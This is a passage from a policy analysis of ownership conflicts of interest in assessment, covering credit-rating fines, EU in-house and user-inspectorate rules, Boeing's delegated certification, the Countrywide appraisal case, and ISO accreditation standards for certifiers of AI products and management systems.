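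ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2021) on the Italian subsidiary explains how this happened. In 144 cases, staff had listed only the company at the top of each corporate group and left out the subsidiaries that Moody's also rated. Faulty code caused another 60 omissions. A further 43 occurred because Moody's identified the fund managers BlackRock and Capital World Investors as large shareholders too late to check their holdings before a quarterly deadline. Mistakes in copying data into the reports caused the remaining 31.

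The underlying information was also poor. Moody's asked the companies it rated about their shareholders and directors. Few replied, and Moody's eventually stopped updating its record of the answers. ESMA's investigators received several conflicting lists of the companies tied to Berkshire.

Moody's also issued one rating that the law prohibited. In March 2015 its British subsidiary rated a £150 million bond from Northern Powergrid (Yorkshire), an electricity company, while Berkshire owned more than 10 per cent of Moody's and had a seat on the electricity company's board. According to ESMA's *Public Notice*, Moody's internal rules exempted ratings that followed from existing ones. Fitch had made essentially the same argument about Renault, and ESMA rejected it again. The prohibited rating added nothing to the total fine, because ESMA punished it together with the faulty exemption that had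 caused it.

ESMA found negligence throughout but no intention to deceive. In setting the fines, it cited how often and for how long Moody's had broken the rules, but not any damage to the quality of ratings. The claim that shareholders obtained better grades therefore rests on the statistics, since neither the Fitch case nor the 2021 Moody's case supports it.

### Rules that tighten as the stake grows

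EU law is stricter for larger ownership ties. If a shareholder owns at least 5 per cent of an agency, and either owns at least 5 per cent of a rated company or sits on its board, the agency must disclose this. If the threshold is 10 per cent instead, the agency can be banned from rating the company. The US rule depends on control, and Korea restricts who may own an agency.

| Rule | Situation | Consequence |
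|---|---|---|
| EU, 5 per cent | A shareholder with 5 per cent of the agency has 5 per cent of the rated company or a seat on its board | The agency must disclose the tie |
| EU, 10 per cent | A shareholder with 10 per cent of the agency has 10 per cent of the rated company or a seat on its board | The agency may not issue a new rating, and must disclose the tie for an existing one and consider changing or withdrawing it |
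| EU, two agencies | A shareholder with 5 per cent of one agency wants 5 per cent of another | The shareholder may not hold both stakes, unless the agencies belong to the same group |
| US, SEC Rule 17g-5 | The agency and the rated company are under common control, or one controls the other | The agency may not rate the company |
| Korea | A large business group wants to own part of an agency | The law limits the size of the stake |

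Rule 17g-5 prohibits an agency from rating a person "associated with" it, which includes its directors, its employees and companies tied to it by control. The rule would stop an agency from rating a sister company, but it would not normally stop Moody's from rating a company in which Berkshire merely held shares, because Berkshire did not control Moody's. The EU's 10 per cent rule also covers sister companies, since their common parent usually owns well over a tenth of each. American and European law therefore differ mainly over minority stakes.

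Korea's limit applies earlier, to ownership of the agency, so only the agency's own shareholders need to be checked. A ban on particular ratings requires checking every rated company against the owner's holdings, which is laborious when the owner is a group with dozens of subsidiaries. The disadvantage of Korea's limit is that it prevents a large group from investing even when the group has no connection with most of the companies the agency would rate.

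### Do the thresholds work?

The Moody's study gives a reason to doubt the 10 per cent line. Davis owned between 5.5 and 8.1 per cent of Moody's, which would be too little to trigger the ban, yet the companies Davis favoured were rated 0.45 notches higher than others. That was not far below Berkshire's figure, although Berkshire's stake in Moody's was more than twice as large. If the estimate is right, a shareholder with less than 10 per cent can influence ratings. The EU rules did not apply in the years studied, so the result does not show whether disclosure would have restrained Moody's.

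A larger gap comes from the second condition, which is based on how much of the company the investor owns, although the investor's motive depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose that an investor owns 16 per cent of an agency and has a portfolio of $60 billion, of which $3 billion is in a company worth $150 billion. That investment is 5 per cent of the portfolio, or 20 times the minimum that Kedia and colleagues used to decide which companies mattered to a shareholder, but only 2 per cent of the company. If the investor had no board seat, the EU's thresholds would require neither disclosure nor a ban.

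Any fixed threshold also gives investors a reason to stay just below it. An investor with 9.9 per cent of an agency avoids the ban, and three friendly investors with 4.9 per cent each could together hold nearly 15 per cent without reaching the first threshold individually. EU law partly addresses this by treating anyone who can exercise "significant influence" over the agency's business like a large shareholder, whatever their percentage. But a regulator has to prove influence, which is harder than reading a percentage from a register. Neither the Fitch case nor the Moody's case depended on this clause.

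Lower thresholds would catch more ties, but a ban at 1 per cent might leave a listed agency with few companies it could rate, because large funds own small stakes in almost every listed company. Moody's internal rules did not count holdings through diversified funds and pension funds. This is sensible for index funds, since one borrower's rating hardly affects their returns.

Moody's failed to collect all the information that even the present rules require. It republished its disclosures with corrections in June 2018, then had to republish those for the last quarter of 2018 three times because of further errors. The penalties may have been too small to make accuracy a priority. ESMA fined the Italian subsidiary €174,000, about 0.6 per cent of its 2019 turnover.

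The best argument for a threshold is that a regulator can enforce it without proving bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that Moody's would grade 30 bonds in every 100 a notch above S&P if it had no tie to the borrowers, and that a tie raises the number to 77. This is a strong bias, equal to the average in the study, but 30 of the 77 generous grades, or 39 per cent, would have been just as generous without the tie. Someone who examined a single generous grade could not tell whether the tie had caused it, and the analyst could give respectable reasons for it either way. The bias becomes visible with hundreds of bonds and a second agency's opinion of each, as it did for the chaebol brokerages. ESMA had only twelve new ratings of Renault and Casino to consider, but it could still show that Fitch should not have issued them.

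## Where may a company or group lawfully inspect its own products?

Regulators of rating agencies try to keep owners from influencing ratings, but some other laws let a company inspect its own products. EU law allows manufacturers to run certain tests in house, and allows an industrial group to approve pressure vessels for its own plants. The US aviation regulator lets Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft. US mortgage lenders have been able to own the firms that value the houses they lend against. A company that wanted to set up an affiliated AI assessor could cite all of these as precedents. But Boeing's arrangement drew heavy criticism after two fatal crashes, and the lender Countrywide faced years of litigation over its appraisal company.

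### In-house tests under EU product law

EU product laws share a set of procedures called modules. Each module sets out the manufacturer's duties and another body's role. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, lists eight modules, A to H, and explains that variants add protection for riskier products without requiring manufacturers to use a more demanding module. Under plain module A, the manufacturer does all the checking. A paper on the European Commission's website suggests this may suit products of low risk and complexity.

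An accredited in-house body offers a little more protection. It is part of the manufacturer, but a national accreditation body has examined and approved it. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for individual product laws, allows such bodies to work under four variants.

| Module | Who answers for the design? | What the in-house body may do |
|---|---|---|
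| A1 | The manufacturer alone | Test particular features of every product |
| A2 | The manufacturer alone | Check products at random intervals |
| C1 | A notified body has approved a sample | Test particular features of every product against the sample |
| C2 | A notified body has approved a sample | Check at random intervals that products match the sample |

An in-house body may never approve a design. Only a notified body can issue the type-examination certificate of module B, or approve a manufacturer's quality system under modules D, E and H. If a law applies module C2 to a kind of heater, for example, a notified body approves a sample heater, and the manufacturer's in-house body then checks whether heaters taken at random from the production line match it.

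The in-house body must be a separate part of the company, and neither it nor its staff may design, make, supply, install or maintain the products they assess. Its reporting lines must protect its impartiality, and it must demonstrate this to the accreditation body. It may serve only the company it belongs to. This stops it from judging its owner's competitors or selling them approvals that look independent, although outside clients could make it less dependent on its owner.

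The decision refers to the "undertaking" that the in-house body is part of, but the article on in-house bodies does not define the word. EU competition law often treats a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking. If the same reading applied here, a sister company might qualify as an in-house body. A narrower reading would allow only a department of the manufacturer.

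### Groups that approve their own pressure vessels

Boilers and chemical reactors can explode, so EU law normally requires a notified body to assess the more dangerous ones. It makes an exception for user inspectorates, which belong to groups that operate such equipment. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014) requires a user inspectorate to have legal personality and be identifiable within its group, with reporting lines that ensure and demonstrate its impartiality. It can therefore be a separate company with the same parent as the plant operator, which makes it a closer precedent for an affiliated AI certifier than a manufacturer's testing department is.

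User inspectorates also have wider powers than in-house bodies. *Conformity and Classification of Pressure Equipment and Assemblies*, a chapter of the directive, allows them to use modules A2, C2, F and G. The directive sorts equipment into four hazard categories, and modules F and G cover equipment in the highest. Under module F, the inspectorate checks every item against a design that a notified body has approved. Under module G, it can approve a dangerous one-off vessel after examining both the design and the finished item, including the final pressure test.

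WGP's *Guideline I-14* (2016), from the EU working group on pressure equipment, allows a user inspectorate to decide whether an unusual material is safe for a vessel under module G, but not under the other three modules. A user inspectorate cannot approve a design for series production or a manufacturer's quality system.

Only plants that the group operates may use equipment assessed under these powers, and the equipment may not carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The group must apply a common safety policy to the design, manufacture, inspection, maintenance and use of its pressure equipment. The inspectorate may work only for its own group. The member state that authorises it must tell the Commission and the other member states which tasks and plants the inspectorate covers.

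A group has more reason to reject unsafe equipment if it keeps the equipment, because it then bears more of the cost of a failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical group can save 2 million by accepting a vessel with a doubtful weld, and that the weld has a 5 per cent chance of causing an explosion that costs 100 million. If the group bears the whole cost, its expected loss is 5 million, so it should reject the vessel. If it could sell the vessel to a buyer who would bear 90 million of the cost, its expected loss would fall to 0.5 million, which is less than the 2 million saved, so it would profit from a false pass.

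This protection is incomplete, because an explosion also harms workers and neighbours. If the group bought the vessel from an outside manufacturer, its inspectorate is checking a supplier's work for a user, which is closer to a second-party assessment than to a company approving its own product.

### Inspection types A, B and C, and what replaced them

The international standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, classifies inspectors by their independence and does not prohibit affiliated ones. The 2012 edition had three types, but the March 2026 edition has only type A and type non-A. ISO (2026) expects this simplification to reduce ambiguity.

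| Type | Can its organisation make or use what it inspects? | Whom may it serve? | Main separation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Anyone | Independence from everyone involved |
| B (2012 edition) | Yes | Only its own organisation | Inspectors take no part in designing, making or using the items |
| C (2012 edition) | Yes | Anyone | Nobody inspects an item they worked on |
| Non-A (2026 edition) | Yes | Anyone | Nobody inspects an item they worked on, unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it |

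NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a comparison of the two editions by Australia's accreditation body, matches the new rules for type non-A to the old clause on type C. The new edition no longer includes the stricter conditions for type B. An in-house inspectorate with its own staff and no outside clients is now classed as non-A, the same as a company whose engineers inspect one another's work.

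Accreditation bodies see the revision more favourably. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, describes the requirements for impartiality and independence as strengthened. That may be true of the general clauses, and individual inspection schemes can still require more than the minimum. But customers learn less from "non-A" than they did from "B" or "C". Inspection bodies have until March 2029 to switch, according to the Irish accreditation body INAB, so the old labels will remain in use for a while.

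A sister company can qualify as type A only under a narrow exception. The standard prohibits a type A body from sharing an owner with a company that designs, makes, supplies or uses the inspected items, unless the owner has "no ability to influence the outcome of an inspection". Similar exceptions apply to directors appointed by a common owner and to managers who report to the same superior.

The exception depends on the owner's ability to interfere, so a promise not to interfere should not be enough. A parent company that appoints the inspector's directors and sets its budget would struggle to meet this test if the accreditation body read it literally. A lenient accreditation body might accept a rule that the parent never contacts inspectors about individual cases. This would rule out direct orders, but the parent could still influence inspectors through their budgets and careers, and inspectors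 could still censor themselves.

The test also covers "similar competitive items". If a conglomerate owned both an AI laboratory and an inspection company, the inspection company could fail the test whether it inspected its sister company's model or a competitor's. It might still qualify as type A for lifts or cranes, because the standard lets a body meet different independence requirements for different work.

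In the NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026), NATA explains that it confirms a body's type during assessment and can change it later. An inspection company that lost its independence in a takeover could therefore apply to become type non-A instead of losing its accreditation. The change requires the company to notify NATA formally, so an outsider might rely on an outdated label for some time after the sale. (Bodies that certify AI products or management systems work under other standards, ISO/IEC 17065 and 17021-1.)

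### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Certifying an airliner takes far more checks than the staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could carry out, so the FAA delegates many of them to the manufacturer under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. At Boeing, the employees who do this work stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

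The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes largely to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down and relied on a single sensor.

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes the results, which a whistleblower gave to Congress. Of more than 520 respondents, 39 per cent believed that they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 per cent of those had experienced it more than once. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion about their dual role.

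Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, noted that 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it, and such fear can keep people from using a procedure they understand.

The survey recorded what employees felt and did not show that any of them approved something they should have rejected. Still, in June 2019 and March 2020 the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020).

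Delegation alone does not explain the crashes, because the FAA failed too. Its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that the FAA did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, almost two years after certifying the aircraft. Some Boeing engineers had predicted key problems with MCAS in June 2016, but their colleagues largely dismissed the concerns or did not address them adequately. As the case for affiliated assessment would predict, people inside the company had the relevant knowledge, but this did not prevent the aircraft's certification.

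The House report, which Democratic staff wrote, is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. Both organisations suggested the certification had complied with FAA rules. The committee thought this made matters worse, because a system that lets a dangerous aircraft comply must be flawed.

Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but gave the FAA more control. The FAA must now approve new members of a manufacturer's delegated unit individually. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers who interfere with delegated staff can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before the FAA delegates certain decisions on critical design features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

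The Act also created the expert panel that reviewed Boeing in 2024 and found that the company could still retaliate against the employees who did the checking. The Act gave the FAA a say in who those employees were, but Boeing remained their employer.

### A mortgage lender with its own appraisal company

Before making a home loan, a US lender usually has an appraiser estimate the house's value, to see how much it could recover if the borrower stopped paying. US banking rules let lenders use their own appraisers as long as those appraisers are independent of the staff who make the loans. Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender in the 2000s, owned an appraisal company called LandSafe.

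Borrowers sued both companies, alleging in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2014) that Countrywide required them to use LandSafe and completely controlled it. An honest appraisal could delay or stop a loan, and Countrywide wanted to package its loans and sell them to Wall Street. The borrowers claimed they had paid for independent appraisals but not received them.

The borrowers' lawyers, Daniel Alberstone, Roland Tellis and colleagues, set out the settlement in their *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2020). The defendants, which included Countrywide's new owner, Bank of America, agreed to pay $250 million, plus up to $2.5 million in administrative costs. The case covered about 2.4 million people and appraisals from 2003 to 2008, so the $250 million comes to roughly $104 per person before legal fees. The lawyers estimated that each borrower would get back at least 22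 per cent of the appraisal fee. The payments therefore refunded part of a fee and did not depend on whether anyone had overpaid for a house.

The parties agreed to settle on 4 November 2019, about ten weeks before the trial was due to start and before the judge had ruled on the defendants' request for summary judgment. Top Class Actions (2020) reported that the court gave final approval in July 2020, and that Countrywide and LandSafe denied wrongdoing and maintained that the appraisals had complied with the rules. The settlement did not establish that LandSafe inflated values, or that it would have behaved differently under another owner.

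A whistleblower case also ended without a trial. Kyle Lagow worked at LandSafe from 2004 to 2008 and accused Countrywide of widespread fraud, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that represented him. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that his suit was one of five that became part of a $25 billion national settlement between the authorities and five mortgage lenders. As part of it, Bank of America agreed to pay $1 billion over federally insured loans. Neither total measures what LandSafe did, because the $25 billion covered five lenders and the U.S. Department of Justice had investigated allegations of loans to unqualified buyers as well as inflated appraisals.

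The case is therefore weak evidence that common ownership corrupts appraisals. Lenders could also pressure appraisers they did not own by threatening to send the work elsewhere. But the motive the borrowers described is plausible. A lender that keeps a loan for thirty years needs to know what the house is worth, while one that sells the loan within weeks mainly needs the appraisal to be high enough.

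### Who checks, and who pays?

| Inspector | Who checks the inspector? | How soon do defects show? | Who pays for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited in-house body | The national accreditation body | Often soon, because others can repeat the test | Customers, and the manufacturer if it has to recall the product |
| User inspectorate | The member state that authorised it | Sometimes after years of wear | Mainly the group, but also workers and neighbours |
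| Boeing's delegated staff | The FAA | The first MAX crash came 17 months after the aircraft entered service | Passengers, airlines and Boeing |
| LandSafe | Bank regulators and state licensing boards, at a distance | Often only when a borrower sells or defaults | Borrowers, buyers of the loans, loan insurers and later Bank of America |

A non-A inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020 has an accreditation body above it, but the other two answers depend on what it inspects.

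The user inspectorate has the strongest incentive to avoid errors, because its group must operate the vessels it approves. If the borrowers were right, Countrywide had the weakest, since it passed much of the risk to whoever bought the loans. Boeing's experience shows that making a company pay for its errors isn't enough to prevent them. Airlines could not fly the MAX, and about 400 finished aircraft were in storage by December 2019. A company that had correctly foreseen this cost would have fixed MCAS. The incentive works only if the people making the decisions believe warnings about a defect, and schedule pressure gives them a reason to dismiss those warnings.

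EU in-house bodies have a different protection in that they mostly run defined tests and make few judgements. Another laboratory can repeat a test if it doubts the result, but a judgement about how pilots will react in an emergency is much harder to repeat.

### Which of these conditions does AI certification meet?

AI certification only partly meets the condition of outside supervision. Accreditation bodies can supervise certifiers of AI management systems, but no such body supervises auditors of frontier models, so nobody comparable would check the reporting lines of an AI developer's in-house assessor. Even a programme with strong legal powers could fail as the FAA did if the developer understood the system much better than its supervisors did.

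The EU's in-house bodies are a poor precedent for approving a new AI model. They exist largely to catch manufacturing errors, such as a loose valve in one heater that the tested sample did not have. Software hardly has this problem, since every copy of a model is the same. The danger comes from the model's design, and in-house bodies are not allowed to approve designs.

The rule that equipment must stay in the group would exclude most commercial AI, such as chatbots sold to the public. A model that a chemical group builds to control its own plants would be a better candidate for an exemption, because the group would suffer much of the harm from a failure. But if the same group used a model to screen job applicants, bad decisions would mainly harm people outside the group, even though the software never left it. An exemption for AI would therefore have to depend on who could be harmed as well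 as on who uses the system.

Some AI faults show quickly. If a customer service chatbot invents refund policies, customers will complain within days. Biased rejections of applicants are harder to notice because each applicant sees only one decision. It is harder still to notice that a model would help with a rare but catastrophic crime. An affiliated assessor is easiest to defend for faults that show quickly, because its mistakes would soon embarrass it.

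Developers could still use something like module C2 for updates. An outside assessor would approve the original model, and the developer's in-house body would rerun agreed tests on each new version, with the outside assessor repeating a random sample of them. This could save a lot of time when updates come every few weeks. However, it would be hard to decide when an update changes the model enough to count as a new design. The outside assessor would have to make that decision, because a developer in a hurry would have an incentive to call a new model an update.

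## Do accreditation standards stop a certifier from certifying a sister company's AI?

An accredited certifier may not certify an AI product that it or its subsidiary makes. The main international standards do not extend this ban to a sister company's product. Instead, they require the certifier to work out how the tie could affect its impartiality, reduce the risk and keep certain staff apart. The certifier is the first to judge whether these steps are enough. Its accreditation body can disagree, but only if it knows about the tie and is willing to act.

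### Which rules apply to which certificate?

Accreditation bodies use different standards for different certificates. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services, so it would apply to a certificate for a medical chatbot. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems, including AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, according to the American National Standards Institute's article *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

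| What the certificate covers | Rules for the certifier | Edition in force |
|---|---|---|
| A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 | 2012, with a new edition in final draft |
| A management system of any kind | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | 2015 |
| An AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | 2015 and 2025 |

ISO confirmed the product standard (ISO, 2012) in 2024 but now lists it for revision. National standards bodies in Europe took comments on the final draft of the new edition from 13 August to 12 October 2026, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), a notice from CEN, the European standards committee. Until the new edition appears, certifiers work to the 2012 text, which the clause numbers below refer to. ISO last confirmed the management system standard (ISO, 2015) in 2020. Europe is also considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42006, and the comment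 period closed on 10 October 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026).

### The ban in the product standard

IECEx is an international system for certifying equipment used in explosive atmospheres. Its *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces the requirements of ISO/IEC 17065 clause by clause.

Under the general impartiality rules, the certifier must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality (clauses 4.2.1 and 4.2.2). It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those that arise from its relationships, and be able to show how it eliminates or minimises each one (4.2.3 and 4.2.4). The standard lists ownership first among the relationships that can create a risk, but states that a relationship does not necessarily create one. Top management must be committed to impartiality (4.2.5).

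Clause 4.2.6 bars the certifier, any other part of its legal entity and any entity under its "organizational control" from designing, manufacturing, installing, distributing or maintaining the certified product. Standards Malaysia's *Relationship between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020), a policy for certifiers in Malaysia, quotes this ban.

For AI, this rule covers more companies than the original developer. A certifier's subsidiary that resells a model through a cloud service distributes it, and one that retrains a model for customers arguably maintains it. In either case, the certifier could not certify the model, even if an unrelated company had built it.

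Clause 7.6.4 gives organisational control a narrow meaning. A certifier has it over another entity if one of these is true:

- The certifier owns all or most of the entity.
- The certifier has a majority on the entity's board.
- The certifier has documented authority over the entity, within a network of companies linked by ownership or board control.

The ban applies only when the certifier controls the other company. A certifier does not control its parent, and sister companies do not normally control each other. The ban would cover a sister company only if the group had given the certifier formal authority over it, and a group that wanted its AI laboratory certified would have no reason to do that.

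Clauses 4.2.7 and 4.2.8 require a certifier to ensure that the activities of separate companies it has a relationship with do not compromise its impartiality. If such a company makes the product, the certifier's managers and the people who review the evidence or decide on the certificate may not take part in that company's activities. In that case, the company's staff also may not help manage the certifier, review the evidence or make the decision.

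This rule is good evidence that the standard allows certification within a group, because it applies when the separate company "offers or produces the certified product". If a related company could never obtain a certificate, there would be little need to say which of its employees must not take part in the decision.

### Parents, sisters and the people who run the tests

A certifier may not certify the product of a company it owns, but there is no outright ban on certifying its parent company's product. Clause 4.2.8 makes this harder in practice, because a manager from the developer who sat on the certifier's board would probably break the rule against helping to manage the certifier. But the developer could fill the board with outsiders, approve the budget once a year and still decide whether the certifier stays in business.

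A group can also escape the ban by transferring shares between its companies. Suppose a holding company owns a certifier, which owns an AI laboratory. The certifier may not certify the laboratory's products. If the holding company buys the laboratory from the certifier, the laboratory and the certifier become sister companies and the ban no longer applies. The holding company still has the same financial interest in the products being certified.

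The certifier no longer receives the laboratory's profits itself, so the ban makes sense as a protection against certifiers that profit directly from their own verdicts. It offers much less protection against an owner that profits from those verdicts.

The rule on separate staff does not cover the people who run the tests. They come under the impartiality rules of other standards, such as the one for testing laboratories. ISO/IEC 17065 lets a certifier outsource tests to a body that is not independent, such as a client's own laboratory. The certifier must manage the work so as to give confidence in the results, and keep records to justify that confidence.

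In principle, then, an AI laboratory's own engineers could test their model and send the scores to the sister company, where a properly separated reviewer would approve the certificate. This arrangement would be easier to accept for a public benchmark that outsiders can rerun than for an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour, where the result depends on how hard the engineers look.

Certifiers can also sell other services to the companies they certify. *Question 48.14 Management of CB's impartiality* (2024), an answer from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, explains that the standard does not strictly prohibit certifiers from advising in fields they do not certify. The certifier has to evaluate the risk. So a certifier could advise its sister laboratory on fire safety and certify the laboratory's chatbot in the same year.

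### How the management system standard differs

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation body, sets out the text of ISO/IEC 17021-1 with the additions from ISO/IEC 42006. Clause 5.2.3, the most important on ownership, requires a certifier to identify, evaluate and document conflicts of interest, including those that come from its relationships. Its top management must then review whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a relationship poses "an unacceptable threat to impartiality", the certifier must refuse the certificate.

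The standard gives only one example of such a threat, a wholly owned subsidiary that asks its parent for a certificate. A certifier therefore cannot certify an AI laboratory that it wholly owns. The example does not cover a laboratory in which the certifier owns 60 per cent, though a sensible assessor would probably treat it the same way.

ISO (2015) defines a certification audit as one carried out by an organisation that is independent of the client. This clearly rules out a department of the developer. It also rules out a certifier that the developer owns, if independence means freedom from another organisation's control. But the developer does not control its sister company, so the definition does not settle whether that company can certify the developer's AI.

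| The developer is the certifier's | Product certificate (ISO/IEC 17065) | Management system certificate (ISO/IEC 17021-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Department, in the same legal entity | Not allowed | Not allowed, because the auditor would not be independent of the client |
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Subsidiary with 40 per cent outside owners | Not allowed | Depends on the risk analysis, but very close to the standard's example of an unacceptable threat |
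| Parent company | No outright ban, but some staff must be separate | No explicit ban, but hard to reconcile with the auditor's independence |
| Sister company | No outright ban, but some staff must be separate | No explicit ban, so it depends on the risk analysis |

The management system standard also describes four kinds of threat to impartiality: self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation. Its example of intimidation is a threat to replace people or report them to a supervisor, which fits the situation of an auditor whose employer shares a parent company with the client. However, this list is part of the standard's principles, which are not "auditable requirements in their own right". An assessor who objected to a sister company's certificate would have to rely on clause 5.2.3 and argue that the certifier had misjudged the risk.

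### Stricter rules for advice than for ownership

Both standards cover consultancy in more detail than ownership. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, neither the certifier nor a company under its organisational control may sell management system consultancy. If another related company has advised the client, the usual remedy is to wait two years before certifying the client's system.

If a group's consulting company helps an unrelated developer write its AI policies, the group's certifier should normally wait two years before certifying that developer. But the certifier faces no fixed waiting period for the group's own AI laboratory if the laboratory writes its policies without help, even though the group has much more money at stake.

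European Accreditation's *Question 47.1* (2024) clarifies that the consultancy ban applies to all three forms of organisational control, not only a majority on the other company's board. A certifier therefore cannot avoid the ban by owning a consultancy and filling its board with outsiders. The ban still does not extend to sister companies, because all three forms require the certifier itself to control the other company.

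The standard prohibits a certifier from marketing its work as linked with a consultancy's. In the same document, European Accreditation decided that a shared name does not by itself create such a link if the consultancy is outside the certifier's organisational control, although the certifier still has to manage the risk. On this reasoning, a shared name probably wouldn't stop "Acme Certification" from certifying "Acme AI". The shared name may even help, since customers would at least suspect a connection.

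### What does ISO/IEC 42006 add?

ISO/IEC 42006 tightens the rules on advice. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not recommend specific solutions for their AI systems. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if they are called "inspections" or "assessments".

None of the standard's additions on impartiality, as NABCB reproduces them, concerns ownership. A certifier that shares a parent company with an AI laboratory therefore faces the same test of acceptable risk as one that certifies a sister company's environmental management. This is a missed opportunity, because a few AI developers have the money to buy or set up their own assessors.

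The insurance requirement affects the owner's incentives, probably by accident. The certifier must have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. In the incentive model, an owner with 60 per cent of the assessor had an expected loss of 18 million from a false pass, because discovery would cost the assessor 150 million. If insurance paid 100 million of this, the owner's expected loss would fall to 0.2 × 0.60 × 50 = 6 million. The insurance protects people with a claim against the certifier, but it also gives the owner less reason to be careful. An insurer could correct this by charging more to cover certificates for sister companies, or by refusing to pay for a false pass that it could prove was deliberate.

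### Guidance that goes further

International guidance in legal metrology, the field that makes sure a package contains the quantity on its label, offers a model for a broader rule. It repeats the example of a wholly owned subsidiary that asks its parent for a certificate, and adds the case of a certifier that belongs to the corporation, holding company or manufacturer requesting certification. The certifier should refuse in both cases.

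The natural reading of this guidance is that a certifier should not work for its own group. A group might argue that it applies only when the holding company itself makes the request, but it would then have little effect, because holding companies rarely pack or manufacture anything. The guidance is a recommendation and does not apply to AI, but it shows that a rule on common ownership needs only one extra line.

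Italy's national accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2019), adopted a list of 36 possible conflicts of interest for management system certifiers, with its opinion on each. The list has applied since June 2020, and several entries are stricter or clearer than the international text.

| Situation | ACCREDIA's opinion |
|---|---|
| The certifier owns shares in a company it certifies | Unacceptable, apart from insignificant holdings bought on the stock market |
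| A company that owns part of the certifier is also its client | Unacceptable, with an exception for public bodies or large clients whose stake is not significant |
| A client finances the certifier | Unacceptable, except in special cases that involve public bodies |
| The certifier belongs to a group that also contains a consultancy | Acceptable if the risk analysis covers it, normally with a two-year wait for clients they share |

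The second row largely covers parent companies, because a developer that owned its certifier would be both shareholder and client. None of the 36 entries covers sister companies. If a holding company owns both a certifier and an AI laboratory, the laboratory owns no shares in the certifier and the holding company is not the client.

The list includes a person who owns shares in both a certifier and its client, but the entry confusingly combines "unacceptable threat" with an instruction to assess the matter in the risk analysis. The list would therefore at least cover a founder who owned both companies personally, but not one who owned them through a holding company.

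Italy's Constitutional Court has taken a firmer view in another field. Italian law prohibited companies that attest whether building contractors are qualified for public works from also certifying. According to ACCREDIA's summary, the court held that the ban also applied to two formally separate companies controlled by the same owners. Otherwise, owners could have avoided it by setting up a second company. ACCREDIA noted that changes in the law were affecting the issue, so the ruling may no longer describe current Italian practice. The court's reasoning still applies well to an AI group that puts its laboratory and its certifier in separate companies.

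Malaysia's policy defines "related body" broadly. Two bodies can be related through common ownership, shared directors, a contract, a common name or an informal understanding, if the tie gives the other body an interest in the certifier's result or a potential way to influence it. Related bodies may not provide consultancy connected with the certification, and for products, consultancy includes designing or manufacturing them. Read literally, this would stop a Malaysian certifier from certifying a sister company's AI product. But the policy is mainly about advice, and a certifier would probably cite its annex, which says there is no specific restriction on what a related body may do as long as impartiality does not suffer.

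There are reasonable arguments against a complete ban on certifying sister companies. A national testing institute and a public hospital that develops diagnostic software may both belong to the state, yet the hospital's managers have no power over the institute and the state hardly depends on the software's profits. Large testing groups can also have distant sister companies they have never dealt with. ISO's approach lets an accreditation body treat these ties differently from those within a conglomerate that owns both an AI laboratory and its certifier. A ban could also accommodate such ties through exceptions for public bodies and small stakes, as ACCREDIA's list does.

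### How accreditation bodies enforce the rules

For sister companies, ANSI is too generous when it says that ISO/IEC 17021-1 "makes that independence real and verifiable, rather than just assumed". The main check starts with the certifier's own risk analysis. The certifier's top management decides whether the threat from its owner is acceptable, and the owner may have appointed that management. If the managers found the threat unacceptable, they would have to turn away their owner's laboratory.

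An accreditation body can reject the certifier's risk analysis, but it is in a weaker position than the European regulator that fined Fitch. That regulator only had to show that a shareholder had crossed a percentage threshold or sat on the board of a rated company. ISO's standards set no thresholds for minority stakes, so an accreditation body can object to a 5 per cent holding or a large loan, but the certifier can always reply that its safeguards have made the risk small enough.

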